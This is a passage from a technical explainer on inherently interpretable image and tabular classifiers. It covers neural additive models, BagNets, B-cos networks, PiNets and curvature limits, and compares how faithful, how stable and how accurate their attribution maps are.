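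Stability depends on how steep the functions are. Agarwal and colleagues wanted their models to fit sudden jumps in the data, so they designed a unit that multiplies its input by e^w. Training starts with w around 3 or 4, a factor of roughly 20 to 55. The additive stability bound still holds, but it may be too large to be useful. On the intensive care data, ordinary units gave smoother functions with a similar AUC.

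A sum of one-pixel functions is a poor image classifier, because even detecting an edge requires comparing neighbouring pixels. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) therefore starts from 278 named features of bird photographs, such as orange legs or a needle-shaped beak. The additive proofs cover the step from these features to the species, but not the ResNet-50 that computes the features from pixels.

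### Finding the smallest sufficient set

Additivity also greatly reduces the computation needed to answer some questions about a model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, February 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest *sufficient* set of inputs. A set is sufficient if, when its inputs are held fixed, the predicted class stays the same however the other inputs vary within a fixed distance of their present values. For an ordinary network, the search can require exponentially many checks, each of which is itself a hard computation.

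In an additive model, the worst effects of different inputs add up. Suppose the class score is 2, the prediction changes below 0, and varying each of four inputs can lower the score by at most 1.9, 1, 0.5 and 0.3. Together, the last three can lower it by at most 1.8, so fixing the first input is enough to keep the prediction from changing. Earlier algorithms release inputs one at a time. In the order listed, they would release the first input and then have to keep the other three fixed.

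The new algorithm first runs a verifier on each one-input network to prove bounds on its output. It tightens the bounds until it can rank the inputs by their worst effect, and then finds the smallest set by binary search along the ranking. For n inputs, the second step needs about log n checks of the whole model. Bassan and colleagues call the first step logarithmic too, but that assumes one processor per input. On a single processor, the number of checks in the first step also grows in proportion to n.

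On a breast cancer dataset, the sets contained 4.0 inputs on average and took 36 seconds to find, compared with 16.6 inputs and 635 seconds for the one-at-a-time search. On the FICO HELOC credit dataset, the sets were also smaller (5.6 inputs against 15.6) but took longer to find (318 seconds against 146). Testing 1,000 evenly spaced values instead of running the verifier took 7 seconds, but only 25% of the resulting sets were sufficient. All the tests used tabular data, and the guarantee covers small changes to the inputs but not their removal.

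### Adding up patches

BagNets are additive at a coarser scale. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) alters ResNet-50 so that each final feature depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier gives every patch a score for each class, and the image's score for a class is the average of its patch scores.

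The patches overlap, which limits what the additive proofs say about pixels. Take a row of four white pixels with patches of two, and add up the patch scores instead of averaging them:

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄

Each patch scores 1. Removing pixels 1 and 4, which share no patch, lowers the output by 2, the sum of their separate effects. But removing the whole first patch also lowers it by 2, twice the patch's score, because pixel 2 also belongs to the second patch. Brendel and Bethge therefore claim exact additivity only for changes more than one patch width apart. Within a patch, the network is as deep and nonlinear as any other, so dividing a patch's score among its pixels raises all the problems of pixel attribution in an ordinary network.

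The patch scores can still show what a BagNet relies on. For "tench", a large fish, high-scoring patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold up their catch. Nothing outside a patch can affect its score. This restriction also prevents a BagNet from using the arrangement of distant parts, so five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bike" than a bicycle would.

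### Weights that depend on the image

Another design gives up additivity but keeps the form of a linear model, with weights that vary from image to image:

f(x) = w₁(x)·x₁ + … + wₙ(x)·xₙ

The scores φᵢ = wᵢ(x)·xᵢ add up to the output by construction. As with completeness in general, this doesn't determine how to divide the output among the inputs. For the output x₁x₂, the weights could be (x₂, 0), (0, x₁) or (x₂/2, x₁/2).

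The scores don't give removal effects either, since the weights change along with the pixels. If z is the altered image, the output changes by

f(x) − f(z) = w(x)·(x − z) + (w(x) − w(z))·z

The first term is what the scores predict. The second term is zero if the weights are constant, as in a linear model. A ReLU network without biases also has this form, and its weights stay constant within a linear region.

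*B-cos networks*, introduced by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the weighted sum in each unit with

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (ŵ·x)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. The unit is linear when B = 1, but B is usually set to 2. The cosine factor multiplied by ŵ gives the unit's input-dependent weights, and multiplying these weights through all the layers gives w(x) for the whole network.

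A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and equals that length only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training for high class scores therefore pushes the weights towards patterns typical of the class, and the resulting maps often look like the object. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that the weights of a ReLU network generally have no such interpretation. The maps' resemblance to the object makes them easier to read but proves nothing further about individual pixels.

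A single unit with B = 2 and ŵ = (1, 0) shows the gap. At (0.6, 0.8), an input of length 1, the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 0.36 and the scores are (0.36, 0). The second pixel scores 0, yet setting it to zero raises the output to 0.6, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. For the same unit and input, gradient × input gives (0.59, −0.23), which also adds up to 0.36.

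The form also does not guarantee stability. In their ImageNet networks, Böhle and colleagues use pairs of B-cos units and pass on the larger output at each position. If the two weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), changing the input from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) changes the attribution map from (0.72, 0) to (0, 0.72).

B-cos networks remove one weakness of gradient × input. They receive each colour value r together with its complement 1 − r, so black pixels can get nonzero scores. The scores add up to the class score, which equals the change in output from an all-zero input. No image corresponds to that input, because a value and its complement always add up to 1. In transformers, the sum leaves out part of the class score. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* explains that this part comes from position embeddings, learned numbers that encode where each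 patch lies.

### PiNets

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that B-cos networks have the linear form only after some algebra. In their *PiNets*, a deep network first computes one coefficient per pixel. The last step multiplies each coefficient by its pixel's value, then sums the products and adds a constant. These products are the scores in the map, so the network computes its output directly from them. If black is encoded as 0, the scores are complete with a black baseline, because every product is zero for a black image and only the constant remains.

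But the coefficients come from a deep network that processes the whole image, so the network could compute the answer first and then encode it in the coefficient of any pixel that isn't black. Lobet and Chiaromonte found something similar when they trained PiNets to detect triangles in synthetic images. With a poorly chosen *decoder*, the part that produces the coefficients, the networks predicted accurately but gave random-looking maps. A decoder that mirrored the earlier layers gave maps that located the triangles fairly well.

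Using the scores to make the prediction therefore doesn't make them informative about the pixels. The other test was flood mapping from satellite images, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy the design loses on everyday photographs.

### Limits on curvature and slope

A network can also keep its pixels' interactions but stay close to linear. If its curvature never exceeds M, setting k pixels with brightness between 0 and 1 to black changes the output by the sum of their gradient × input scores, with an error of at most

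M · k / 2

For M = 0.01, the error is at most 0.005 for one pixel and 5 for 1,000 pixels. The map is also stable, with a Lipschitz constant of at most the largest slope plus M. When M is zero, both results reduce to those for the linear case.

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks, so the network can't meet a limit on how fast its gradient changes. The classifier itself therefore needs smooth units such as softplus. Its attribution map then describes the model in use rather than a smoothed copy of it.

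Limiting a network's slope doesn't by itself stop the gradient from jumping, but it tightens Lin and colleagues' stability bounds for Occlusion and the Shapley value. In Fel and colleagues' tests, such a limit reduced accuracy only slightly.

Training has to enforce these limits for all images, because penalizing the curvature at the training images does not guarantee that it will be low at new ones. Merely scaling down all the class scores also shrinks M, so M has to be small relative to the gaps between those scores.

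### Accuracy, and whose network the map explains

The table compares restricted image classifiers with ordinary ones on ImageNet. The BagNet figures are top-5 accuracy, and the others are top-1 accuracy.

| Restricted network | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 87.6% | VGG-16 | 90.1% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.5% | VGG-16 | 90.1% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9% | ResNet-50 | 76.1% |
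| B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5% |
| B-cos ViT-Ti (small transformer) | 60.0% | ViT-Ti | 70.3% |
| B-cos ViT-L (large transformer) | 75.1% | ViT-L | 75.8% |

The B-cos restriction thus barely lowers accuracy for some designs but lowers it by up to ten percentage points for others. BagNets and B-cos networks are also slower. BagNets processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, and Böhle and colleagues report up to 60% more computing time for B-cos networks.

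A more basic objection is that the restricted network may not be the one people use. An auditor who has to explain the classifier a hospital has already installed can't choose a B-cos network instead. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by converting trained networks into B-cos networks. Some of the changes, such as adapting the first layer to the extra colour values, leave the network's output unchanged. But removing the biases and raising B from 1 to 2 alter the output, and the network then needs further training.

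The maps become clearer because of the changes that alter the network. In a test with grids of photographs, 21.4% of the positive scores fell in the correct photograph for an ordinary ResNet-18, and 87.6% for the fully converted network. The new map explains only the converted network, which may have learned to use different pixels from the original. Conversion raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 71.5% but lowered that of a more thoroughly trained ResNet-50 from 80.9% to 77.3%.

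Brendel and Bethge tested whether the map of a restricted network can replace that of an ordinary one. They masked the 100 small squares that a map scored highest and measured the probability that VGG-16 gave to its leading class. The probability fell to 0.15 with the map from the 17-pixel BagNet and to 0.25 with Integrated Gradients computed on VGG-16. The two networks evidently respond to similar regions in many images. But a BagNet's map doesn't depend on VGG-16's weights, so it would stay the same even if VGG-16 had learned a shortcut that the BagNet had not.
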